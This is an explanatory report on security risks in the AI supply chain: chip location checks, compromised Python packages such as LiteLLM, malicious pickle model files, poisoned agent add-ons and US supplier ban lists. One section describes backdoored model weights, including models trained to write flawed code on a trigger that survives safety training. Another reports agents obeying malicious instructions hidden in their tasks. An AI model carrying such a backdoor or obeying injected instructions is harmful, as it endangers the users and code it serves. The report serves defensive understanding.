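The security objection to a location function is that attackers could exploit it. It adds code that handles outside messages, and a flaw in that code could affect every chip that runs it. Anyone who stole the resulting records would know where the world's AI data centers are. Foreign buyers may also fear that a government will later turn a location check into a remote off switch. China's regulator raised this concern when it questioned NVIDIA about the H20.

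This risk depends on the design. A function that only signs a reply with the chip's existing attestation key adds a fairly small risk. A remote off switch would be far more dangerous, because anyone who stole its control key could stop a whole data center. The committee text that Rehman quotes requires verification and does not mention shutting chips down. On-site audits would add nothing to the chip, but they cost more and inspectors can be fooled.

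On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill, which would newly require companies to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within days. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) identifies the Chip Security Act as one of three export bills in the package.

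Even a perfect location check would do little against tampering in transit. A server is switched off while it travels, so its chips cannot respond to a ping, and a server that someone opened in a warehouse would still report the correct location once it was installed in its rack.

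## How do attackers get into the open-source software and models that AI relies on?

An attacker who alters one popular software package can reach thousands of AI developers within hours. On March 24, 2026, a code editor on an engineer's computer at the AI company FutureSearch automatically started a small helper tool. The tool depended on LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program call many companies' AI models through one interface. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) records that the computer installed 77 packages, including a version of LiteLLM that an attacker had uploaded six minutes earlier.

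The engineer got LiteLLM without asking for it because it was a dependency, a package that another package needs to work. Dependencies have their own dependencies, and a program called a package manager downloads them all, usually from a public package index such as PyPI for Python, the language of most AI work, or npm for JavaScript. In *LiteLLM Hack*, Willison (2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM. About 88 percent of them did not restrict the version enough to exclude the malicious releases.

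Each installation therefore relies on people and systems that the user never sees.

| Where trust enters | What the user assumes | Where the assumption failed |
|---|---|---|
| Package index | The name leads to the right package | torchtriton, 2022 |
| Build system | The package matches the public source code | Ultralytics, 2024; LiteLLM, October 2026 |
| Maintainer's account and keys | Only the real developers can publish | LiteLLM, March 2026 |
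| Model hub | A model file contains only a model | Malicious files on Hugging Face |

### A confusing name: torchtriton

PyTorch's developers publish a "nightly" test version of the library every day. In 2022 that version needed a package called torchtriton, which they kept on their own index. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the public Python package index, and the package manager fetched that one because it gave PyPI priority. This kind of attack is called dependency confusion.

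Linux users who installed PyTorch's nightly version between December 25 and 30, 2022 received the malicious package. PyTorch (2022) found that the package could read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the home folder. It hid the stolen data in DNS queries, the lookups that computers use to find internet addresses. The malicious code ran only if a program loaded the package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some users who installed it probably lost nothing.

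PyTorch's developers learned of the package on December 30, renamed their own package and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI. According to Wiz (2022), the person who made the copy denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Outsiders can't check either claim, and taking people's private keys goes well beyond what a demonstration would need.

### A poisoned build: Ultralytics

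Ultralytics makes a popular library for recognizing objects in images. Its developers keep the source code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where an automated build system packages it and publishes it to PyPI. In December 2024, attackers tampered with the build cache, which stores files that the system reuses to save time. The build then added malicious code that was not in the public source code, so reviewing the source would not have revealed it.

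The attackers published two malicious releases this way, then two more using an old PyPI token, a kind of password for publishing packages, that the project had never revoked. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the releases were available for over 12 hours and installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on victims' machines.

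Users noticed the attack before any official body did. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) describes one report that the published package differed from the code on GitHub and another that processor use had jumped to 100 percent. Cryptocurrency mining is easy to spot because it needs a lot of computing power. A program that copied a few passwords and then stopped would have attracted much less attention.

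Investigators could reconstruct the attack because the project used build provenance, a signed record of which source code and build system produced a package. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the first releases had these records and the later ones did not. The first releases must therefore have come through the project's real build system, while someone uploaded the later ones with a token.

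### How the LiteLLM attack reached Mercor

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a program that scans software for flaws. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's build system downloaded it without requiring a known version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that all steps of the build shared one environment, which also held long-lived publishing credentials. The compromised scanner could read those credentials, and the attackers used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.

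LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malware looked for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The second version also included a small file that ran the malware whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM.

A mistake in that file made the malware start a new Python process, which ran the malware again, and so on without end. FutureSearch's laptop reached 11,000 processes and froze. The engineer restarted it and investigated with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, whose first diagnosis was that its own runaway processes were the cause. With its help, the engineer found the malicious file at 11:40 UTC and emailed PyPI's security team at 11:58. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that someone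 then closed the public warning from the LiteLLM owner's GitHub account while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were online and how often they were downloaded. LiteLLM said they were online for about 40 minutes, and Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are more credible because it runs the index, and because FutureSearch's engineer downloaded a fresh malicious copy at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload. Download counts don't measure the number of victims, because one company's automated systems may fetch the same package hundreds of times a day.

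One confirmed victim was Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), Mercor told the experts that an intruder had access to some of its systems from March 24 to 30 and downloaded personal information. The notice wrongly calls LiteLLM a code scanning tool, perhaps because Mercor confused it with Trivy. The intruder had access for far longer than the malicious package was on PyPI, which is possible because removing a package does not cancel the keys it has already stolen.

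The full extent of the theft is unclear. The Record reports that the hacking gang Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. A lawsuit summarized in *Mercor Data Breach* (2026) by Hausfeld, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, alleges a much larger theft, including about 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. Mercor did not say in its notice whether the intruder took AI companies' training data. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost its business with Meta because of the breach, though by July it was in talks to double its valuation.

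### LiteLLM's second compromise

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process with separate environments and signed releases. On October 21, 2026, attackers still managed to release a malicious version, which LiteLLM (2026) said its own pipeline had "built, signed and published".

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this attack to May 27, when a developer accidentally published the master key to an experimental tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of all the company's code. The attacker used that token to obtain two engineers' tokens.

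A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

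The malicious version of LiteLLM stayed on PyPI for about an hour and 43 minutes. The security company Wiz estimated 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could use. Criminals run AI services on such accounts and leave the owners with the bill. By late October, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach from this release.

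### Model files that run code

Many model files use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and one of those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. A model's author needs this to save complicated objects, but an attacker can use it to run a hidden program as soon as somebody loads the model.

In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. One opened a connection that let a remote operator control the victim's machine. Researchers testing the site's defenses may have uploaded some of the files, but any that contained a working attack were still dangerous.

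Security scanners probably flag far more models than are actually malicious. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million model repositories on Hugging Face and found "unsafe" or suspicious features in 51,700 models. MalHug, a 2024 academic system, examined more than 705,000 models and identified 91 as malicious, or about one in 7,700. At that rate, only about 180 of the models Protect AI flagged would be malicious. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different methods and MalHug surely missed some malicious models, but it suggests that the great majority of flagged files are capable of doing something dangerous without being malicious.

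JFrog claims that the scanner it sells removes more than 96 percent of other scanners' false alarms on the site and found 25 malicious models that the others had missed. The 96 percent figure is the reduction in false alarms, not the share of all alerts that are false, which nobody has measured independently.

Attackers can also evade scanners. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models whose files were deliberately broken. Python ran the harmful instructions at the start of each file before it reached the damaged part, but Hugging Face's scanner failed on the damage and did not flag the files.

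A safer solution is a format that cannot hold instructions. Hugging Face's Safetensors format stores only the numbers in a model and a description of how to arrange them. It has become common, but a 2025 study of the loading tool PickleBall found that about 45 percent of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Since January 2025, PyTorch has by default refused pickle instructions outside an approved list. Researchers then found that attackers could bypass the same protection in older versions, so users also need to update. Neither Safetensors nor PyTorch's restriction helps if a model comes with a separate Python program and the user agrees to run it.

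### Backdoors in the weights

A model can also be harmful even if its file is safe to open. A backdoor can be spread across a large model's billions of weights, leaving no suspicious instruction for a file scanner to find. The backdoor affects only what the model writes or does, but that may be enough to cause serious damage if the model can send emails or change code.

In 2023, as a demonstration, the French company Mithril Security edited a small open model to give a false answer about who first walked on the Moon. The edited model scored within 0.1 percentage points of the original on a standard test, so ordinary testing would miss the change. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that differed by one letter from that of the real developer, EleutherAI.

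More elaborate backdoors can survive retraining. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that they had trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with deliberate flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. In another experiment, which Anthropic published in October 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size tested, up to 13 billion parameters. That backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and 250 documents may not be enough to plant one more useful to an attacker.

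A developer who downloads a model can test it on many inputs, but is unlikely to guess a well-chosen trigger. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's internal activity. It works best when a trigger always produces the same output, so a backdoor that makes the model occasionally write flawed code would be harder to catch. No widely known attack using backdoored weights has had real victims. Attackers have had little need for them while stolen passwords work so well, though a successful backdoor might never become public. A backdoor split between the model and an altered chip would be even harder to find by examining the model.

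### Add-ons for agents and invented package names

AI agents use add-ons to read email, search files or control other programs. Some add-ons connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. Others, called skills, are folders of instructions and code. An agent often has its user's passwords and permissions, so a malicious add-on can do a lot of harm without breaking into anything.

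In September 2025, Koi Security described an MCP add-on for the email service Postmark that had behaved normally for 15 versions. The next version secretly sent a copy of every email to the add-on's author. A check when the user first installed the add-on would have found nothing.

Estimates of how many skills are dangerous depend heavily on the definition. In February 2026 Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a public collection for the agent program OpenClaw, and classified 341, or 12 percent, as malicious. Nearly all of them came from one campaign. Around the same time the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found critical security problems in 13 percent. It confirmed malicious code in 76, or 2 percent, which is still high for software that people install with access to their email. Both companies sell security products, and the collections change quickly, so these rates are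 not a reliable guide to the risk in December.

Coding models give attackers another opening when they recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to follow the advice. In a study presented in 2025, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. Of the packages the models recommended, 19.7 percent did not exist. The average was about 5 percent for commercial models and 22 percent for open ones. When the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts ten times, 43 percent of the invented names appeared every time, so an attacker could predict which names to register.

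The models in that study are now old, and current models may invent fewer names. But many now install packages themselves, so a person has no chance to notice an unfamiliar name first. The researcher Bar Lanyado registered one invented name, "huggingface-cli", as an empty package and recorded more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems that copy everything on PyPI probably account for some of them.

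### Pinned versions, waiting periods and signatures

A developer can pin a package to an exact version so that a new malicious release is not installed automatically. A lock file does this for all direct and indirect dependencies and records a hash of each one, so that the package manager can reject altered files. LiteLLM's official server image was not affected by the March attack because it used pinned dependencies. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest.

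Pinned software still needs updates. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that ignores any package published within a set period, such as the last three days. The next table shows how a three-day cooldown would have affected past attacks, including the one on XZ Utils, a compression tool in many versions of the Linux operating system.

| Attack | Time before discovery or removal | Would a three-day cooldown have helped? |
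|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | About 5 days | Only for the first three days |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | About 5 weeks | No |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Over 12 hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI | Yes |

If everyone waits to install new packages, users can't catch malware early. FutureSearch caught the March attack only because it installed the package within minutes. But security researchers also scan new packages on PyPI without using them, so they would still have time to find malware during a cooldown. A bigger drawback is that a cooldown can delay urgent security fixes, which PyPI advises developers to let through. For most companies, a lock file with a cooldown is probably the best protection for its cost.

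Signatures and build provenance help detect packages that didn't come from a project's usual build system. In March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM directly to PyPI, with no matching release on GitHub. A package manager that required provenance from LiteLLM's usual build system would have rejected the upload. The October version would have passed the same check because it came from the real build system and carried a real signature.

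PyPI also encourages "trusted publishing", in which the build system receives a credential that expires within minutes. This leaves no permanent token to steal, though an attacker who controls the build system can still publish. In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with short-lived credentials too. That protects the key, but would not by itself have stopped the October release.

Model developers have begun to use similar methods. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a standard tool for signing models in April 2025, and NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its own catalog. A signature would expose Mithril's copy of the EleutherAI model if the user checked whose signature it was, but it can't reveal a backdoor that the real developer added or failed to notice.

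### Software and AI bills of materials

An SBOM is most useful after an attack. A company with an accurate one for every program can search for the bad LiteLLM versions and find out within minutes which machines need new passwords. But FutureSearch's helper tool fetched its dependencies each time it started. An SBOM written the week before would have listed an older, clean version of LiteLLM, so the company would have needed a record of what each machine installed.

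An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) has to cover more than software. Joint guidance from eight countries' cyber security agencies, including the NSA, treats data, models, software, hardware and outside services as separate sources of risk. It recommends verifying where data and models come from, checking their hashes or signatures, preferring file formats that cannot run code, and scanning and testing models before use. This advice is sensible, but organizations must still decide for themselves how much testing is enough, which is the hard part of guarding against backdoored weights.

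In 2026 a G7 cyber security working group set out voluntary minimum contents for an SBOM for AI. They cover the SBOM itself, the system as a whole, and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance metrics. Two widely used SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, already have fields for models and datasets, so the main obstacle is obtaining the information.

Public documentation of AI models and datasets has large gaps. Weixin Liang and colleagues found in 2024 that only 44 percent of about 75,000 models on Hugging Face had a model card, a page describing what a model is and how its developers made it, though those models accounted for 90 percent of downloads. Only about one in six of the models with cards described the model's limitations. An audit of more than 1,800 text datasets by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, found that popular hosting sites omitted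 the license for over 70 percent of them. These studies did not examine finished AI bills of materials (AI-BOMs), but a tool that fills in an AI-BOM from such pages will produce one with the same gaps.

A complete AI-BOM would still depend on the developer's honesty, as an HBOM does. It can identify the dataset a developer used, but not the 250 poisoned documents inside it.

### Do unpaid maintainers make AI less secure?

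Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that AI relies on. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, 60 percent of open-source maintainers were unpaid. Someone using the name Jia Tan exploited this reliance on volunteers to attack XZ Utils. They spent about two years helping its overworked volunteer maintainer, became a trusted co-maintainer, and then hid a backdoor in the software. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why logins were taking half a second too long.

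The package indexes are also short of staff. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies partly on volunteers to report malware. Alpha-Omega, an outside funding program, supports the positions of two PyPI security specialists.

Paying maintainers does not solve the problem by itself, since Ultralytics and LiteLLM are both companies with paid staff. Their failures involved old credentials, shared build systems and relaxed rules. Funding automatic checks at package indexes such as PyPI may do more good than small payments to individual projects, because a single improvement there protects everyone who uses the index. In March 2026, a report from trusted researchers triggered PyPI's automatic quarantine of Telnyx, another package compromised through the Trivy incident. Even so, the malicious version was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

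Volunteers can also cut off supply. In 2016 a developer withdrew an 11-line JavaScript package called left-pad after a dispute, and thousands of other projects failed to build. npm, the registry that hosted the package, restored it within hours. Software can be copied instantly at no cost, so a company that keeps its own copies of the packages it uses can cope with such a withdrawal far more easily than with the loss of a chip supplier.

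### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish many of the strongest open-weight models, which are models whose weights anyone can download. A study by researchers from MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere found that Chinese models accounted for 17 percent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are a poor measure of commercial use, but American companies do build products on Chinese models.

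A cut-off would have little immediate effect because the weights keep working on the buyer's own machines and the developer cannot recall them. If a Chinese company stopped publishing new versions, users would be left with an aging model, but they could switch to another open model after retesting their products. Switching takes weeks or months, compared with years for an advanced chip.

Tampering is the more serious concern, but the evidence for it is thin. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious flaws 19 percent of the time for ordinary requests, and 27 percent of the time when one type of request mentioned Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted this behavior. It suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have caused it by accident, though the flawed code would be just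 as dangerous for programmers.

That September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents running on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. This result shows that the model resisted attacks poorly, not that it had a backdoor, and developers may have improved later versions.

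Running the weights on one's own servers prevents data from going to China through the developer's online service, but it does not remove a backdoor. A company can reduce the damage a backdoor could do by limiting what the model may do, denying it access to passwords, and having a different model or a person review the code it writes. These precautions also make sense for American and European models, whose training data may contain undetected poisoned documents.

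## How do lists of trusted and banned suppliers work?

Few buyers can open chips or study every line of firmware, so many must instead decide whether to trust the supplier. Governments make that decision for their own agencies, and sometimes for everyone else, by publishing lists. An approval list names suppliers or products that officials have checked, and certain buyers must choose from it. An exclusion list names those that buyers must avoid.

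A new company has to qualify for an approval list before it can sell, but under an exclusion list it can sell until officials notice it. Checking every acceptable product takes much more work than naming a few dangerous companies, though, so approval lists mostly serve narrow military needs.

### Lists that approve

The US Defense Department started its Trusted Foundry program in 2004 with a contract for secure chip production at IBM. The department now accredits companies separately for design, mask making, fabrication, packaging and testing. An office called the Defense Microelectronics Activity examines each applicant's ownership, security clearances and procedures for protecting designs and chips. Department rules require chips made specially for important military systems to come from accredited suppliers, but commercial buyers can use any supplier.

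A company can lose its accreditation if it fails a later review, and a change of owner can also disrupt supply arrangements. In 2015 IBM sold its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, which belonged to an Abu Dhabi state fund, and the US Defense Department had to make new arrangements to keep using them. Accreditation is evidence that a company follows careful procedures, but it doesn't prove that each chip is free of tampering.

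The program is little help to a buyer of AI accelerators because it does not cover TSMC's plants in Taiwan. In 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced chips for defense under special security measures.

The Defense Department created the Blue UAS (uncrewed aircraft systems) list in 2020 so that military units could buy small drones without investigating each one. Reviewers check a drone's cyber security and make sure critical parts, such as flight controllers, radios and cameras, don't come from China. The list now matters to civilian buyers too, because drones on it are exempt from the import restrictions on foreign drones until January 2028.

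### Lists that exclude

Five American schemes matter most for AI hardware. They overlap, but a company can be on one list and not on another.

| Scheme | Who decides | What it forbids | How a company gets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 of the 2019 defense act | Congress named Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua; the defense secretary can add Chinese companies | Agencies may not buy the listed equipment, or sign contracts with companies that use it as a substantial part of any system | Congress changes the law; the director of national intelligence can grant waivers |
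| Section 5949 of the 2023 defense act | Congress named the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC; the defense and commerce secretaries can add others | From December 2027, agencies may not buy many electronic products that contain these companies' chips | Congress changes the law; some agency heads can grant waivers |
| 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" | Defense Department | The department may not sign contracts with listed companies from June 2026, or buy their products through others from June 2027 | The department removes it, or a court orders removal |
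| Federal exclusion orders | A council of agencies recommends an order; the head of Homeland Security, Defense or national intelligence issues it | Agencies and contractors under the order may not supply or use the product | The company persuades the official to withdraw the order, or wins in court |
| Covered List | A national security body, the Commerce Department or Congress | New models cannot get the authorization they need for sale in the US | The body that made the decision reverses it |

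Section 889 affects AI data centers even when no government work takes place there, because a cloud company that wants a federal contract cannot rely on Huawei equipment in its commercial network. Under Section 5949, server makers that buy memory from CXMT, a Chinese company, during the current shortage could lose federal customers a year from now.

Each scheme requires different evidence. To add a company under section 889, the defense secretary must reasonably believe that the Chinese government owns or controls it, or is otherwise connected to it. For the 1260H list, the Defense Department looks for ties to China's military or contributions to its defense industry. The department doesn't hold a hearing before listing a company, but the company can sue. The Chinese toolmaker AMEC sued and came off the list in December 2024. In September 2025 a judge rejected several of the department's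 claims about the drone maker DJI but found enough evidence to keep it listed.

The federal government issues exclusion orders under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company normally gets notice and 30 days to reply, although officials may withhold classified evidence. It can then petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the final notice, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The government has seldom used these orders. The first public one, in September 2025, concerned the Swiss software company Acronis and covered intelligence agencies' contracts.

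The Covered List has the widest effect on private buyers. Most electronic devices give off some radio energy and therefore need authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, before anyone can import or sell them. The FCC can add equipment to the list only after another body makes a qualifying decision. It must then update the list and may not reconsider the security evidence.

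### From named companies to whole categories

The FCC's first Covered List, in March 2021, included the same five Chinese companies as section 889. Over the next three years the FCC added the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and several Chinese telecom carriers. Buyers could still get equivalent products from almost any other supplier.

Congress had ordered the FCC to add DJI and Autel, two Chinese drone makers, to its list of banned suppliers by December 23, 2025, unless a security agency cleared them. The FCC's listing went further and covered drones and critical drone components from every foreign country, according to Mondaq. The FCC's notices and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, cover later developments.

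| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 22, 2025 | Foreign-produced drones and critical components join the list |
| January 7, 2026 | Drones on the Blue UAS list, and those with enough American content, become exempt |
| March 23, 2026 | Foreign-produced consumer routers join |
| June 15, 2026 | Toy drones come off |
| June 26, 2026 | The FCC bars further imports of older models from companies listed by 2024 |
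| July 22, 2026 | The FCC votes to bar devices containing key hardware from certain listed companies |
| July 28, 2026 | Foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robots join |
| August 20, 2026 | The inverter category becomes narrower |

The Commerce Department had been preparing its own rules for drones and small routers. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) says the government switched to the FCC partly for speed. In July, for example, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC its decisions on inverters and robots on a Monday, and the FCC updated the list the next day (FCC, 2026). The paper adds that the FCC's lawyers want challengers to seek a review by the full commission before going to court, which could delay a judgment for a long time.

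The categories are narrower than their names suggest. "Routers" covers only consumer models for homes, not the large routers and switches in AI data centers. "Robots" excludes fixed factory arms. The inverter entry is the most relevant to AI, because data centers use inverters with their batteries. Since the August revision, it covers devices that can communicate remotely and operate in parallel with the public grid, so a backup unit that never runs in parallel with the grid may not be covered. The FCC had not added optical transceivers to the list by early December.

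Inverters and robots can count as "foreign-produced" even if they are assembled in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains that, to avoid the label, a product generally has to be made in the United States, with domestic parts accounting for more than 65 percent of the cost of its components. A robot assembled in Ohio from $1,000 worth of parts would therefore need over $650 worth of American ones. The threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029. For routers, production also includes design and development, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026).

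The July vote extended the older company bans to components. Since October 13, 2026, a device cannot get authorization if it contains a "logic-bearing" component from a listed company that could not get the same device authorized as its own product. *Covered List Roundup*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the FCC soon blocked two products that contained parts from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary. No central list names every company whose components trigger the rule, so manufacturers have to trace where their chips come from. The FCC has asked for comments on requiring hardware and software bills of materials, which would make this tracing easier to check.

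### Exemptions and security updates

A manufacturer in one of the four categories can ask for a conditional approval, so a category ban works much like an approval list. The Defense Department (also called the Department of War) decides on robots, and either it or the Department of Homeland Security can decide on the other three categories.

Applicants must disclose every owner with at least 5 percent of the company, the origin of each component, the supplier of the software updates and any part with only one source. They must also present a plan, with dates and funding, to manufacture in the United States. The disclosures help officials look for hostile control. The manufacturing plan could reduce the risk of a supply cut-off years from now, but it does not make routers on sale today safer.

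Approvals for routers last up to 18 months. Netgear, an American company that manufactures abroad, received one in April. *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company Asus got approval until March 2028 and that TP-Link, which began in China, still had none in September. Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers* names two more recipients. Approvals for robots began in September, and approvals for inverters began in November.

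Manufacturers have little recourse if officials refuse or delay. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices* notes that the guidance for those two categories sets no deadline for officials to decide and describes no appeal. Applicants must file by January 1, 2028. An applicant that knowingly misleads the government can never apply again.

The bans also created an unexpected security problem. Under a rule the FCC had adopted in October 2025, makers of covered equipment could no longer use the normal procedure for changing authorized models. Read literally, the rule would have stopped them from fixing security flaws in devices that Americans already owned. The FCC waived the rule for drones in January and for routers in March, and later extended both waivers into 2029. It waived the rule for inverters and robots on the day it listed them.

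These waivers allow software and firmware updates but generally not new hardware. For example, manufacturers have to request separate permission to replace a chip that is no longer available, and the FCC first granted such a request for a robot in October. The waivers also leave open a way for a hostile manufacturer to send malicious firmware. Cutting off updates would probably be worse, because criminals anywhere could then exploit every newly discovered flaw. This makes it hard to remove a supplier's influence once its devices are in use.

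### The case for and against category bans

Companies can escape a ban on named firms by changing their names, selling through a partner or licensing their designs. Officials then have to discover the connection, as they did with Hytera's PowerTrunk brand, and prove it while the products keep arriving. A category ban shifts that work to the manufacturer, which must reveal its owners and suppliers before it can sell a new model. The FCC has investigated suspected cases of listed companies' products being sold under other brands, but nobody has published a count of such cases.

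Some products also remain a risk after delivery. The government's decision on inverters cites a foreign manufacturer that remotely disabled units it had already sold, after a commercial dispute with a distributor. A government with power over that manufacturer could order it to do the same. The decision on robots cites a flaw that let an attacker take over certain humanoid robots and spread to others nearby. Foundation for American Innovation's *Protecting against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) defends the wider list by citing the dangers of DJI and Autel drones.

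But most of this evidence concerns China. Squire Patton Boggs observes that the published decisions on inverters and robots contain far less about manufacturers in allied countries, though the bans cover them equally. Disruptive Competition Project's *A Tailored Approach to Meet National Security Objectives* (2026) asks why a router from a trusted company in Japan or Mexico should face the same restriction as one from ZTE. Approvals have so far gone mostly to companies from the United States and allied countries, which limits the harm but also suggests that the original bans were too broad.

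The industry's cost estimates are hard to compare. The Disruptive Competition Project, part of the trade group CCIA, estimates that the restrictions based on place of production will cost $4.4 billion over five years. CCIA (2026) puts the cost of all the year's Covered List actions at $5.3 billion, or $7.7 billion if the FCC also adopts its pending proposals. CCIA represents large technology companies that would bear some of these costs. Even the highest estimate is small compared with American spending on AI data centers, but many smaller businesses and households would also bear the costs.

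Critics also object to the process. The FCC can add a category without asking for public comment, and officials need not publish any classified evidence behind the decision. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) considers the FCC's treatment of Huawei and ZTE between 2019 and 2022 more deliberate, more precise and better able to survive a lawsuit. The toy drone and inverter corrections support the critics' objection, because public comments might have exposed both mistakes before the bans took effect.

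An automatic exemption for allied countries would fix much of the overreach, but only if officials also checked who owned each company. Otherwise a Chinese company could qualify by opening a plant in an exempt country. The Chinese companies Innolight and Eoptolink already make transceivers abroad, in Thailand. Officials could let allied companies with no Chinese owner sell new models immediately and audit them later. That would preserve competition and let officials reserve slower investigations for doubtful cases.

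### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used its supply-chain powers against Anthropic, an American AI company whose Claude models defense and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

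On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that defense contractors could not do business with the company, even on unrelated work. In letters dated March 3, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, section 3252 of the military code and section 4713 of the 2018 supply chain act. This designation is separate from a federal exclusion order, which the government had not issued against Anthropic by spring 2026.

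Two courts reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on section 3252 and most of its other claims. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a four-page memo as the government's entire rationale. The memo relied on the idea that Anthropic kept backdoor access to Claude after delivery. By the time of the ruling, no one disputed that Anthropic had no such access, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

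The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. Lin found that the measures punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and went beyond what the law allowed. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before calling it a risk, and that the Pentagon continued contract talks afterwards. She also confirmed that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

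The section 4713 case went directly to a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to pause the designation, although it recognized that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On September 25 the court upheld the designation. This did not overturn Lin's ruling, because the two cases concerned different laws.

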